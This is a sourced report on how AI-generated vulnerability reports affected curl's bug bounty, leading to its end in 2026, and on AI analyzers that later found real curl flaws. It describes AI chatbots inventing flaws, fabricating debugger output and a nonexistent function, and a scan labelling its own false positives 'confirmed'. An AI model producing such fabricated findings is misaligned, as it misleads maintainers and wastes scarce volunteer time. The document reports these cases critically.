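# Daniel Stenberg on AI-generated vulnerability reports to curl

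## curl's bug bounty and the invented reports it received

Daniel Stenberg founded curl, a free tool for transferring data over a network, and still leads its development. People run curl from the command line, and other programs build in its software library, libcurl, to transfer data. Since January 2024 Stenberg has documented, mostly on his blog, how people use AI to search curl for security flaws. At first, strangers sent the project long, well-written reports of flaws that did not exist. Stenberg came to call these reports "AI slop". He explained in *ignore the slop* (2026) that the term covers only content that is wrong, misleading or otherwise bad. An accurate report written with the help of AI is therefore not slop.

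Flaws in curl matter because so many devices contain curl. *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026) gives the project's usual figure of perhaps thirty billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions, printers, game consoles and kitchen equipment. In curl's documentation, the developers put the number at more than twenty billion and say they are guessing from trends. The project itself is small. Stenberg's slides for *Open Source Security in spite of AI* (2026) list about 180,000 lines of code, 1,400 authors over the years and one full-time employee.

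curl is a C program, and C does not stop a program from writing past the end of the memory it has reserved. An attacker who controls the excess data can sometimes use this mistake, called a buffer overflow, to run code on the victim's machine. curl has had real buffer overflows, which helps make an invented one believable.

### How curl handles a vulnerability report

curl's developers separate a vulnerability, which is a bug that an attacker could use to harm users, from "just a bug", which is any other defect. In the years when the invented reports arrived, anyone who suspected a vulnerability reported it through HackerOne, a commercial platform where only the reporter and curl's security team could read the text. Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, described what came next. A team member answered, on average within an hour. Several members then assessed the claim,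 which took anything from hours to days: they studied the code, questioned the reporter and ran the reproducer (a program or set of steps that triggers the flaw) if there was one. They dismissed most reports at this stage and moved ordinary bugs to the public tracker.

If the flaw was real, the team and the reporter agreed on a severity of LOW, MEDIUM, HIGH or CRITICAL. Under curl's disclosure policy, a LOW flaw is very hard or unlikely to be exploited, while a CRITICAL one lets a remote stranger easily take over a system in a common configuration. Ratings above MEDIUM are rare; Stenberg counted two among about eighty confirmed vulnerabilities over some five years.

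The developers then wrote a fix and an advisory, and reserved a CVE, a numbered entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. They held back the fix for a HIGH or CRITICAL flaw until about 48 hours before the release that contained it, because someone reading the fix could work out the flaw. After closing a report, they published the whole exchange on HackerOne, whether or not the claim was valid, so anyone can read the invented reports.

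Seven people did this work in 2025. Stenberg has worked on curl full time since 2019, but the other six work on it part time and might have only three hours a week for it, as he wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025).

### The bounty

A bug bounty is a programme that pays outsiders for reporting confirmed vulnerabilities. curl opened one on HackerOne in April 2019. In *curl + hackerone = TRUE*, Stenberg (2019) reasoned that security researchers, who have limited time and many projects to choose from, would spend more of that time on a project that paid them. The initial maximum rewards were 500 dollars for a LOW vulnerability and 2,000 for a CRITICAL one. Stenberg reported in *bug-bounty reward amounts in curl* that donations soon exceeded payments, so the security team agreed to pay more.

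In 2021 the Internet Bug Bounty, a HackerOne programme that raises money from large companies, took over the bounty payments. Stenberg had been sceptical after poor experiences with earlier outside funders. He agreed partly because curl's team would still have sole say over what counted as a vulnerability (Stenberg, 2021, *curl joins the reborn IBB bug-bounty program*).

At its height, curl's bug bounty offered from 500 dollars for a LOW vulnerability to 10,000 for a CRITICAL one. Stenberg gave that range in a talk at FOSDEM, an open source conference in Brussels, in February 2026, as reported in *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026). He called the top prize a "pipe dream" and thought it explained why so many reporters labelled their findings critical. The largest reward anyone had received by October 2023 was 4,660 dollars, according to *How I made a heap overflow in curl*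 (Stenberg, 2023). In 2025 a MEDIUM vulnerability typically earned 2,500 dollars, according to curl's bounty rules.

Stenberg published the first full accounting that bears on AI in January 2024, in *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*. The project had received 415 reports since 2019. The team had confirmed 64 of them (15%) as vulnerabilities, and another 77 were mostly ordinary bugs. The remaining 274 (66%) were neither. Rewards came to a little over 70,000 dollars, roughly 1,100 for each confirmed vulnerability.

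Two thirds of the reports were already worthless when AI was writing very few of them. Stenberg did not consider this much of a problem. Some people searched the source code for suspicious patterns or ran a scanner, then submitted the output in the hope of a few dollars, but the team could quickly recognise and discard these reports. With AI, it took longer to see that a report was worthless.

### Three invented reports

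In October 2023 the team was about to publish CVE-2023-38545, a real vulnerability it had rated HIGH. curl's *CVE-2023-38545* advisory describes a buffer overflow in the code for SOCKS5, a protocol for reaching a server through an intermediary. An overlong host name could trigger it. Stenberg had announced the upcoming disclosure, but the details were still secret. The day before publication, a HackerOne user reported that the code changes for the fix were already on the internet.

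The claim was false. If it had been true, attackers could have studied the fix while every user was still exposed. The publicly available changes were for older flaws, and curl had published them on purpose. The user's text combined details of several past vulnerabilities to describe an event that never happened. The user had also volunteered that the finding came from Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, which helped Stenberg close the report quickly.

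The WebSocket report of 28 December 2023 was harder. WebSocket is a protocol that keeps a two-way connection open between a program and a server. In *Buffer Overflow Vulnerability in WebSocket Handling* (2024), the HackerOne user hackers_ pointed to a line in curl's WebSocket code that used `strcpy`, a C function that copies text without checking whether it fits in the destination buffer. The line copied an encoded random value. If the value was longer than the buffer, the user argued, the copy would overwrite neighbouring memory and an attacker might run their own code. The user proposed replacing `strcpy` with `strncpy`, which takes a maximum length.

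All of this is standard advice, and `strcpy` has caused many real overflows. The weak part was the reproducer. Its three steps were to trigger the WebSocket function with a "crafted request", supply a value that exceeds the buffer, and observe that the code uses `strcpy` without a proper check. The user gave no request or value, no step produces a crash, and the last one amounts to rereading the source line.

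Stenberg found the report better than the average first submission. It was in good English and included a fix, and the user who submitted it had a decent reputation score on HackerOne. He sent a standard acknowledgement. Nineteen minutes later, after reading the code three times without finding the overflow, he asked exactly where it would happen. The user's answers contained more invented details, and after several exchanges Stenberg closed the report that afternoon.

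One commenter on Stenberg's post noted that the checks around the `strcpy` call already did what `strncpy` would do. Another noticed that one of the user's replies began with "Certainly! Let me elaborate on the concerns raised by the triager", which reads like a chatbot's answer to someone who had pasted in the team's question. Stenberg said only that the replies had several signs of AI and that he did not know for sure.

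By May 2025, the invented reports included purported evidence. *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit* (evilginx, 2025) described an attack on curl 8.13.0 through HTTP/3, a recent version of the protocol that carries web traffic. HTTP/3 runs several streams of data over one connection. In the described attack, a malicious server would declare streams 3 and 7 dependent on each other, and the loop would corrupt curl's memory. The user supplied a patch for a server program, an attack script, a launch script and a rule for detecting the attack on a network.

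The report also included output from the debugger GDB, a tool for stopping a program and inspecting its memory. It showed curl crashing inside a function named `ngtcp2_http3_handle_priority_frame`. One of the processor's registers supposedly held the value 41, the code for the letter A, repeated eight times, and the attack script sent long runs of that letter. An expert would expect to see this after a successful overflow.

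The function does not exist, as a text search of the source code shows, and the rest of the report depends on it. Stenberg later put the case on a slide headed "LIES". The debugger session and the register contents were made up, and the crash does not happen. The patch's version identifiers, 1a2b3c4 and d4e5f6a, also look like placeholders. The team closed the report on the day it arrived, but according to Brockmeier, Stenberg told the FOSDEM audience that he had been inexperienced with such material and had "wasted far too much time" on it.

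### "Better crap is worse"

In the January 2024 post, Stenberg argued from the Bard and WebSocket cases that "better crap is worse". A human has to read every security report, and the more plausible a false one looks, the longer it takes to refute, because showing that a flaw is absent means following the code through every path the reporter mentions. Security work also takes priority over nearly everything else in the project, so time spent on a false report delays bug fixes and new features without making users safer. Stenberg added that the work is draining, and his later slides warn that a team worn down by false reports may reject a true one.

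The three cases fit the argument, but Stenberg chose them as examples and did not measure anything with them. Before AI, someone who wanted to report a flaw usually had to spend hours finding one, which kept the number of reports down. With AI, a person could ask a chatbot to find a flaw in curl and make it sound horrible, then send off the result. Money was one motive, but Stenberg also thought that many reporters sincerely believed the chatbot had found something.

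Stenberg learned to recognise the style of AI-generated reports. They are too polite, and he told the FOSDEM audience that no human ever opened a report with "I apologize, but I found a problem". The English is perfect, the titles have capitals on every word, and the text is full of long dashes, emoji and bullet points. When the team asks a question, the answer is another long text that apologises and changes direction, because the reporter is copying messages between the team and the AI. Length is another sign, since bad reports from humans tend to be a few lines without enough explanation, according to Open Source Security's *Curl vs AI*, a summary of an interview with Stenberg from May 2025.

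None of these signs shows whether the flaw is real. Stenberg made this point in January 2024, when he defended people who use AI to translate. Many reporters are not fluent in English, and he saw nothing wrong with their using a tool to phrase what they had found, so he would not treat traces of AI text as an immediate red flag. The policy is fair, but it means the team must still check the substance of a report that looks machine-written. Stenberg expected that maintainers would in time learn to dismiss reports on style alone, and thought this would be unfortunate for people who use AI honestly to translate.

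In the same post, Stenberg was sure that people would keep looking for shortcuts to the reward money, and he strongly suspected that more AI rubbish was coming. He was equally sure that AI tools would appear that could find security problems at least some of the time, although he had yet to see a good example. He suspected that adding even a tiny intelligent human check would make the output of any such tool much better, and that this would stay true for a long time. The rubbish came first, but working tools followed, and by early 2026 curl had fixed more than a hundred issues that those tools had found.

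### What the false reports cost

By July 2025, AI slop made up about 20% of the year's submissions, by Stenberg's estimate, and only about 5% of submissions had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. Identifiable AI slop accounts for only part of the drop from 15%. If one report in five is slop and the other four are as good as before, the confirmed rate falls only to about 12%. Stenberg also saw more of what he called "human slop", equally worthless reports that the team often suspected were AI-generated but could not immediately identify as such. The 5% figure also rests on few cases, about three vulnerabilities in half a year at the two submissions a week he reported.

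He also wrote that each report occupied three or four people, for perhaps 30 minutes each and sometimes for as long as three hours. One report therefore took between 1.5 person-hours (three people for half an hour) and 12 (four people for three hours). At that rate, the eight that arrived in the week before he wrote would take 12 to 96 person-hours. If each of his six colleagues had three hours for curl that week, they had 18 hours combined.

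The lower the confirmed rate, the more of this work the team does for each real vulnerability it learns about. The following illustration divides the effort of assessing one report by the confirmed rate, assuming that true and false reports take equal effort.

| Confirmed rate | Reports per real vulnerability | Person-hours per real vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | about 7 | 10 to 80 |
| 5% | 20 | 30 to 240 |

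On that assumption, the time spent per real finding triples. The assumption is wrong, and the true increase is probably larger, because most of the false reports behind the 15% figure were crude ones that the team could discard at a glance. Fixing a real flaw and writing its advisory take extra time at either rate, and counting that work would make the proportional increase somewhat smaller. curl's bounty payments are small compared with these hours, but they were the part of the arrangement that the project could most easily change, and in the same July post Stenberg asked whether curl should stop offering them.

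## From an AI disclosure question to the end of the bounty

Before ending the bounty, curl's developers tried other ways to discourage bad reports. In May 2025, the month of the HTTP/3 report, Stenberg announced two new rules in a post that the blogger Willison reproduced. Anyone reporting a vulnerability on HackerOne would have to say whether they had used AI to find the problem or write the submission, and the team would instantly ban anyone who sent AI slop. Stenberg compared the reports to a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker sends a server so many requests that it cannot serve anyone else. He wrote that the project had not yet received a single valid security report made with AI help.

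### The question, bans and ridicule

Reporters could still use AI, but anyone who answered yes to the disclosure question could expect a stream of follow-up questions meant to establish that a thinking person was behind the claim. The approach relied on honest answers, yet admitting to AI use only brought the reporter more work. According to Brockmeier's account of the FOSDEM talk, Stenberg said it worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting that they had used AI.

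Bans had a similar weakness. In January 2024 Stenberg wished HackerOne would let him ban a user, then discovered that it already did. By July 2025 he considered the threat of a ban "rather toothless", because a banned user could open a new account. There also seemed to be a thousand more reporters for each one who left. The team can ban someone only after reading the false report, so a ban saves no time on a person who would have sent just one.

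HackerOne also lowers a reporter's reputation score when a project closes their report as "not applicable". Stenberg thought this was a mild threat to experienced users and pointless against new ones, who have no score to protect. A good score doesn't guarantee a sound report either, since the user who reported the invented WebSocket overflow had a decent one.

The remaining option was publicity. By January 2026 curl had been publishing even the worthless reports it received for about a year, and Stenberg kept a separate list of the AI slop, which had 21 entries by July 2025. He also mocked some of the reports on the social network Mastodon. A project notice, quoted in Tsai's *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, warned anyone who might waste the team's time on "crap reports": "We will ban you and ridicule you in public".

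In the 16 January 2026 issue of his newsletter, *Daniel's week*, Stenberg defended ridicule as one of the better ways to teach people never to report a flaw they do not understand and cannot reproduce. He had just had a long discussion with a reporter who accused him of ruining their professional life. Stenberg thought this was exaggerated, since he knew the reporter only by an alias, but the conversation reminded him that many of these reporters are ordinary people misled by AI. He wrote that he needed to show restraint because one might be a teenager who made a single mistake. At FOSDEM he said that public shaming had worked to some degree but had not stopped the reports.

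In December 2025, Stenberg added a sentence to the submission page asking reporters to be brief and not to use AI to pad their case with hundreds of lines. That month, Stenberg (2025) also posted a chart of HackerOne reports per year with the comment "This is not working". He wrote that reports were rising sharply in number and falling sharply in quality.

curl had less trouble with AI-generated pull requests, which are proposed changes to its code. About 200 automated jobs build and test each proposal, and nobody needs to look at it until it passes. The team has no comparable test for a written claim that a flaw exists.

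### A fee, or no reward

In the July 2025 post, Stenberg gave the project the rest of the year to decide what to do. By then the bounty had paid a little over $90,000 for 81 confirmed vulnerabilities, and he had considered it a success. He asked HackerOne for more tools to control submissions, though he wasn't sure what they should be, and discussed two changes curl could make itself.

One option was to charge a fee for each report and refund it if the report was sound. This would shift some of the burden of checking reports back to the senders. A reader of Brockmeier's article suggested charging ten dollars and paying twenty for each real bug. A reporter would then have to be right half the time to break even, which would discourage guessing. It would also penalise careful researchers, because even before the decline the team confirmed only about 15% of reports as vulnerabilities, and many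 of the others described ordinary bugs.

A small fee would be much less effective if curl kept its usual rewards. If the fee were a refundable ten dollars, one 500-dollar reward for a LOW vulnerability would cover the fees lost on fifty failed reports. People who sincerely believed their chatbot's findings would probably pay too, since they would expect a refund.

Stenberg agreed that a fee would slow people down, but found it hostile for a project that wants to be open to everyone. Neither curl nor HackerOne had a system for collecting one. In January 2026 he added that international payments are complicated, that refunds and disputed charges create work, and that a fee would keep out some people with genuine findings. He did not rule out charging a fee later.

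The other change was to stop paying for vulnerability reports. Stenberg expected this to put off people who ran random AI queries hoping to earn money, but also some highly skilled professionals. He was not certain it would end the flood of reports, because so many reporters seemed to think they were helping.

### The decision of January 2026

curl received seven reports within sixteen hours in the week before 16 January, bringing the year's total to twenty. Some described real bugs, but none described a vulnerability. Stenberg had proposed removing the bounty from curl's documentation on 14 January, and the press reported this well before he explained it. When a Mastodon user doubted that the change would stop the slop, he replied that nothing could, but that removing "a strong incentive" might slow it, according to heise online's *curl: Project ends bug bounty program*.

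Stenberg (2026) gave the full explanation on 26 January in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*. The programme would close on 31 January, after 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than 100,000 dollars in rewards, or roughly 1,150 dollars per vulnerability. The Stack, a technology news site, found only 16,300 dollars in rewards on curl's HackerOne profile. That figure probably covers only the rewards that curl itself paid before the Internet Bug Bounty took over in 2021. Stenberg had put those at almost 17,000 dollars.

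He gave three reasons for closing it:

- AI slop had exploded in 2025 and was wearing the team down.
- Reports that were not obvious slop had also become worse, presumably because AI had misled their authors in less visible ways.
- More reporters seemed to act in bad faith. They argued at length that a finding was critical but rarely wrote a fix or helped to improve curl.

The share of reports that were confirmed, once above 15%, had been below 5% since the start of 2025. Stenberg acknowledged that part of the fall might be unrelated to AI, because researchers could have found the easy flaws in the bounty's first five years. That would explain fewer real findings, but not the sharp rise in submissions.

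From February, curl paid nothing for a report, whatever its severity. The bans and public ridicule continued. Curl also stopped taking reports on HackerOne and asked people to use the private reporting function on GitHub, which hosts its source code, or send an email. Stenberg thought leaving HackerOne would make the end of the bounty more obvious, and that a project without rewards did not need the platform. He had no complaint about HackerOne, which had hosted the programme free of charge.

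### A month on GitHub

The team had assumed that GitHub would be good enough because so many projects use it. Within a week, Stenberg had a list of 14 things he missed. On 25 February, he called the move to GitHub a mistake and announced that curl would return to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards (Stenberg, 2026, *curl security moves again*).

Some of GitHub's shortcomings created security risks or extra work. GitHub emailed the full text of each report to the team, which could not turn this off, so an undisclosed flaw could leak through any mail server that handled the message. Team members could not discuss a report there without the reporter seeing, and someone had to add the team to each report by hand. The team also could not enter its own CVE numbers, although curl is authorised to assign them.

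Other gaps weakened the measures against slop. The team could not publish a rejected report and mark it as invalid, which had been its main way to expose bad reports. It also could not label reports as AI slop to count them later, or block a user directly from a report. With email, the team found it hard to see which cases still needed attention when several were open at once.

### Whether money drew the reports

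Stenberg suspected that the prospect of money was a large part of why curl suffered. The security company Socket gave this some support in May 2025, when it wrote that AI-generated fake reports were earning payouts from some bounty programmes. But a reward alone cannot explain the rise in reports to curl. In a HackerOne comparison that Stenberg published with his decision, curl's volume rose sharply over four quarters, while volume stayed mostly flat or declined slightly at other open source projects that pay bounties, including the programming language Ruby, the web framework Rails and Node, a system for running JavaScript on servers. curl may have attracted more people because of its fame or the size of its top reward, but these causes cannot be separated from the comparison alone, and Stenberg left the question open.

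Projects that offer no bounty can also be flooded with AI-generated reports. At FOSDEM, an audience member said such reports had increased by 600% at their project, which had never offered a bounty, and asked what to do when there was none to turn off. Stenberg answered that every way of limiting reports also makes it harder to report real problems. This is a single unnamed project, and no count was given, but the increase is consistent with his view that many reporters sincerely believe in their findings. The Linux kernel's security list also went from two or three reports a week to about ten. Willy Tarreau, a developer quoted by Willison (2026), attributed the whole increase to AI slop but did not discuss rewards.

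Curl's experience after the bounty ended is more direct evidence, though Stenberg's early readings of it conflict. On 4 February he wrote on Mastodon that ending the bounty "may not make much difference". *Daniel's week* of 12 February 2026 said that the number of reports was going down, though some slop had already reached the GitHub inbox. On 25 February he wrote that the inflow had "dried out substantially", but wondered whether people had not found the new address. *Daniel's week* of 27 February 2026 counted eight reports in the month curl took them through GitHub. New ones had arrived as soon as HackerOne reopened, as if they had been held back until then.

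Putting his scattered counts side by side helps to separate the reward from the platform.

| Period | Where people reported | Reward | Reports per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to early July 2025 | HackerOne | yes | about 2 |
| 1 to 16 January 2026 | HackerOne | yes | about 9 |
| February 2026 | GitHub | no | about 2 |
| Week to 20 March 2026 | HackerOne | no | 6 |

In February the team removed the reward and left HackerOne at the same time, so either change could have caused the drop in reports. In March it returned to HackerOne without restoring the reward, and the weekly number of reports roughly tripled. This suggests that leaving HackerOne caused much of the February drop, although a single week in March is weak evidence.

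The reward may have affected the quality of reports more than their number. In *Daniel's week* of 13 March 2026, Stenberg still called it "way too early" for conclusions and said only that slop might have dropped. No reporter had asked about the missing money. In the 20 March issue, he wrote that obvious slop was still less frequent than before the bounty ended. By April he no longer considered slop a problem, but AI tools had also improved by then. When a reader asked what curl had done to get better reports, Stenberg (2026) replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed".

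The feared loss of good reports did not appear in these first weeks. One of the eight GitHub reports described a real vulnerability, a mistake that had been in the code for more than two decades. That proportion is close to the old confirmed rate, although one case is too few to establish a rate.

### The case for keeping a bounty

HackerOne's co-founder Michiel Prins told The Stack that a programme can limit slop and still pay, but conceded that open source projects might find this harder because they have few resources and want to stay open to everyone. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) reported that, after curl's return, HackerOne advised its customers to narrow the scope of their programmes, tighten their submission guidelines and combine AI-assisted sorting with human oversight. HackerOne does not object to AI as such. Its vice-president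 of operations, Lee, wrote in *Navigating the AI Wave* (2026) that researchers are responsible for the quality of what they submit, whether a person or a tool produced the first draft.

HackerOne introduced the measure that best answers Stenberg's complaint about bans after curl had closed its bounty. Between July and September 2026, the platform began to require proof of identity from anyone submitting to a programme that pays, which makes it harder for a banned user to return under a new name. Programmes without rewards remain open to all, so the requirement does not protect curl. Lee dated the start of AI-driven volume to February 2026 and called January the "human-only submission era". That may describe the platform's total numbers, but curl had received invented AI reports through HackerOne since 2023, and Prins had acknowledged AI slop in TechCrunch's *AI slop and fake reports are exhausting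 some security bug bounties*.

Bugcrowd, a competing platform, kept its bounties and added penalties. Its *Sloptimism is breaking any system built on human validation* lists permanent bans for mass submission, and a 30-day suspension and identity check after ten invalid reports in a row. The suspension does not affect someone who opens a new account after each invented report. In another Bugcrowd article, *How lazy hacking killed cURL's bug bounty*, a hacker blamed careless researchers for the closure and called it bad news for curl. Both platforms make money from bounty programmes, so they have an interest in this view.

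GitHub, which runs a bounty for flaws in its own products, now requires each submission to include a working proof of concept that demonstrates real security impact, according to Help Net Security. This rule would have excluded the WebSocket report but not necessarily the HTTP/3 one, because a team would still have had to check its fabricated evidence.

Even if curl had kept its bounty, it would probably have needed new funding, because HackerOne has since paused the Internet Bug Bounty, which had paid curl's rewards. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* quotes the company as saying that AI-assisted research was finding more flaws, faster, and that this had changed the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them. Google also stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open source reward programme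 on 1 October 2026, according to *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026), a study of AI's part in open source bug reports.

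## AI tools that found real flaws in curl

On 11 August 2025, curl received a security report from the team behind Big Sleep, an AI agent that Google DeepMind and Google's security researchers at Project Zero built to search software for unknown vulnerabilities. Three months earlier, Stenberg had written that curl had received no valid security reports made with AI. In *A new breed of analyzers* (2025), he called the Big Sleep report the first that seemed to have used AI to find and describe a security problem in curl accurately. He did not know how much of the work people had done, and wrote that the reporting process "felt very human".

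The flaw concerned cookies, the small pieces of data that a website stores with its visitors. An encrypted site can mark a cookie as secure, which should stop an unencrypted site with the same host name from replacing it. The advisory *CVE-2025-9086* (2025) explains that curl could read past the end of a one-byte piece of memory when it compared the two cookies' paths. Depending on what lay beyond that byte, curl might crash or let the unencrypted site overwrite the secure cookie. An attacker could not control or guess those contents, and also had to run the unencrypted site or intercept the connection. The curl team rated the flaw LOW, and Stenberg wrote the fix.

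### The lists from ZeroPath and Aisle

In mid-September Joshua Rogers, a security researcher new to the project, reported a flaw in curl's support for FTP file transfers with Kerberos, a login system. The flaw was real, but the feature was so broken in other ways that nobody could reach it, and the developers deleted the feature. Rogers then sent them more than two hundred other suspected problems, most of which he had found with ZeroPath, a commercial tool that uses language models to search source code for defects.

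The length of the list surprised Stenberg, because curl's developers already ran several conventional analyzers and dealt with every warning. He and Stefan Eissing, another maintainer, got through it in a couple of days and merged about 50 fixes. Rogers followed up with lists of 47 and 158 issues. Stanislav Fort of Aisle, a company with its own AI analyzer, sent about twenty more. He had separately reported a real vulnerability on 23 September. By *Daniel's week* of 17 October 2025, the developers had reviewed 809 suspected issues from the two tools, and had confirmed and fixed about 15% of them.

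That comes to roughly 120 fixes. Four days later ZeroPath (2025) claimed nearly 170 for its tool alone. Its count included 20 code changes that Rogers had proposed himself before he shared the raw output, and curl had run a few more scans by then, which may explain part of the gap. Stenberg's lower figure is safer because ZeroPath was also promoting a product, and its article ends by inviting readers to book a demonstration.

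curl had once confirmed the same share of its bounty reports, 15%, but there the team counted only vulnerabilities, and here it counted any defect worth fixing. The rejected items were different too. Many were trivial or a matter of opinion, and Stenberg saw few obvious false positives. The entries he published name a file, usually with line numbers, and give the reason for the complaint in a few sentences. A developer can check such an entry much faster than pages of invented debugger output.

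About a quarter of the issues on the first list led to a fix, but only about one in eight of the roughly 600 issues that followed did. Stenberg noticed the decline and thought the developers had made most of the easy fixes.

### How AI code analyzers differ from older ones

A conventional analyzer usually needs a build, which is a version of the program compiled for one system with one set of options and outside libraries. People can build curl in countless combinations, so no single build contains all its code, and the analyzer never examines the rest. AI code analyzers read the source directly and can cover all of it. Stenberg considered this a primary reason for the long lists, since the tools were checking code that hardly any other analyzer had reached.

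AI code analyzers also use information outside the program's instructions, such as programmers' comments. One comment in curl described an argument of the function `Curl_resolv` as optional, but the function always wrote to it and would crash if a caller left it out. The developers corrected the comment. An outdated comment can also mislead the tool into reporting a flaw in correct code.

Language models have also learned a lot about the outside libraries that curl calls and the protocols it implements. In curl's Kerberos code, a library function returned memory that curl had to release. If a message was not four bytes long, curl stopped early and never released the memory. This leak had gone unnoticed for over a decade.

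A flaw in curl's handling of TFTP, a simple protocol for transferring files, shows how a tool can use a protocol's specification. A TFTP server sends a file in numbered blocks, and the client acknowledges each one. The server chooses a port, a number that tells apart the conversations on one machine, and the client must ignore packets from anywhere else until the transfer ends. curl did not check this, so an attacker on the same network could take over a download:

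1. curl requests a file, and the server sends block 1.
2. The attacker sends curl a packet labelled block 2, which has to arrive before the server's own.
3. curl saves the attacker's data as part of the file and replaces the server's address in its records with the attacker's.
4. curl sends its acknowledgement to the attacker, who can now supply the rest of the file.

The faulty code is valid C and doesn't misuse memory, so a tool that searches for suspicious patterns has nothing to flag. A test with an honest server would also pass, because all the packets come from one place. A reader has to know the TFTP rule to notice that the code for it is missing.

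ZeroPath advertised that its tool could identify "completely novel issues" and wrote that a traditional scanner would never have detected any of its examples from curl. Those examples include memory leaks, which older analyzers also look for. Stenberg described most of the findings as ordinary small mistakes, such as mixed-up variables and misread return codes. He saw the tools as the next step after compiler warnings, code analyzers and fuzzing (feeding a program large amounts of random or malformed input). He called this "more evolution than revolution" but added that he might be speaking too early. In May 2026 he had not yet seen an AI report a new kind of vulnerability, only new cases of familiar kinds.

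### The Mythos scan

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it considered too good at finding security flaws to release publicly. It gave selected companies early access and offered access to open source projects through the Linux Foundation. Stenberg accepted but never got access. Someone who already had it scanned curl for him instead, and he received the results on 6 May.

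The scan covered 178,000 lines of code and produced five "confirmed security vulnerabilities", Stenberg wrote in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). He was amused that an AI had confirmed its own findings. After several hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one as a vulnerability, rated LOW. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were false positives about limitations that curl's documentation already describes. The results also included clear explanations of about twenty other bugs, with barely any false positives.

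Stenberg had expected a much longer list. He concluded that the hype around Mythos was "primarily marketing" and saw no evidence that it found more flaws, or more advanced ones, than earlier tools. Aisle, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes over the previous eight to ten months, and probably to a dozen or more CVEs.

Stenberg cautioned that the earlier tools had easier bugs to find, that a bug count does not measure severity, and that Mythos might do better on code other than curl. He also wrote that all modern models were good at finding flaws, and that a project that did not use them was giving attackers time to find its flaws first.

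Some of the replies collected in SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* attributed the short list of findings to years of auditing of curl, including scans with other AI tools. They contrasted curl with the browser Firefox, where Mythos had helped Mozilla find more than 270 vulnerabilities. Erik Cabetas of Include Security, however, had heard of results like curl's from several organisations with access to Mythos. The blog post *on curl and mythos* (2026) noted that another scan might find more, since a language model's output varies between runs, but considered it more likely that Mythos was only a little better than its contemporaries.

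On 24 June the developers released curl 8.21.0 with fixes for 18 vulnerabilities, four MEDIUM and 14 LOW, the most in any curl release up to then. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* credited a community effort that followed the Mythos scan. The oldest flaw, from March 2001, let libcurl keep using an existing connection after a program had switched to a different certificate for identifying itself to the server. This flaw was in the code when Mythos scanned it, so the scan's short list was not simply due to a lack of flaws in curl. The list also does not show the most that Mythos could have found, because Stenberg was judging a single scan and could not try other instructions.

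Aisle found six of the 18 flaws, including the one from 2001. Rogers, whose lists had made ZeroPath well known at curl, reported all six as an Aisle employee.

### Aisle's findings and a HIGH vulnerability

curl's developers had been using Aisle's analyzer since February 2026, alongside other AI tools. On 24 August Stenberg posted that only three vulnerabilities were waiting for the next release. Mythos, ZeroPath and Codex Security had nothing further to report. Aisle then scanned the code, and by the next day curl had 29 reports from it. Within days the security team accepted six of them as vulnerabilities, all LOW. According to Aisle, one of the other 23 was a false positive and the rest were valid minor bugs.

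Fort (2026) emphasised in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* that Stenberg had published the other tools' empty results before Aisle began, and that curl's developers decided which findings were real. This strengthens the comparison, because Aisle could not choose the baseline afterwards or judge its own findings. But Fort's score of "six to zero" makes the comparison look fairer than it was. Developers had already fixed what the other tools found in earlier scans, so the zero reflects only what those tools could still find in August. Aisle would also have had little reason to publicise a scan that found nothing.

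Three weeks later, on 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a more serious flaw, CVE-2026-92392, which the company's new OSS-Scanner had found. In *A UAF turned RCE*, Stenberg (2026) called it one of the worst vulnerabilities in curl in a long time.

libcurl keeps a record in memory for each transfer. If a program was uploading a file over HTTP/2, a malicious server could interrupt the upload in a way that left libcurl with a reference to the record after the program had freed its memory. While shutting down, libcurl could then download data from the server into that same memory and treat it as the old record. The record contains the address of code to run next, so the server could choose what ran on the victim's machine.

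A successful attack needed an upload of about 135 kilobytes and detailed knowledge of the victim's system, and left only about 23 bytes for the attacker's code. Stenberg thought a crash was far more likely, and the team rated the flaw HIGH rather than CRITICAL. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026), he counted only two earlier HIGH ratings since 2021. The team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. Stenberg called the report and its reproducer "awesome", and presumed that Anthropic's AI models had been involved.

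The flaw affected users of a published version, so it was probably already in the code that Aisle searched in August. Different tools evidently miss different flaws, and even three empty lists did not mean that curl had none.

The 14 October release that fixed Tong's finding also fixed 18 vulnerabilities that Aisle had found in an audit. This brought the company's published CVEs in curl to 35: five from 2025, six from June, six from September and these 18. Stenberg wrote in *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026) that no other group or individual had ever found as many. Aisle, which became part of the AI company Cohere in November, sells such audits and uses Stenberg's praise in its advertising, but curl's team confirmed each of the 35 vulnerabilities. It is less clear how much the software did alone. Fort describes the system as autonomous, while Stenberg credited "a team of skilled humans" with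 backing up its findings. In January 2024 he had predicted that even a small human check would greatly improve such tools.

### Forty-five claims from OSS-Scanner

At the end of October, Max Dymond, a curl maintainer, enrolled the project in OSS-Scanner, Anthropic's scanning service for important open source software. On 5 November, the developers received an automated email reporting 45 vulnerabilities, one rated MEDIUM and the others LOW, along with 23 ordinary bugs. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that he filed the 45 claims over several days to spare the team.

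The team accepted five as vulnerabilities, all rated LOW. It classed 36 as just bugs and three as not bugs. The last claim was completely wrong because curl's existing behaviour was correct, and the proposed change would have created the vulnerability described in the claim.

| Scan | Claims or reports | Vulnerabilities | Just bugs | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos, May 2026 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
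| Aisle, August 2026 | 29 | 6 | 22 | 1 |
| OSS-Scanner, November 2026 | 45 | 5 | 36 | 4 |

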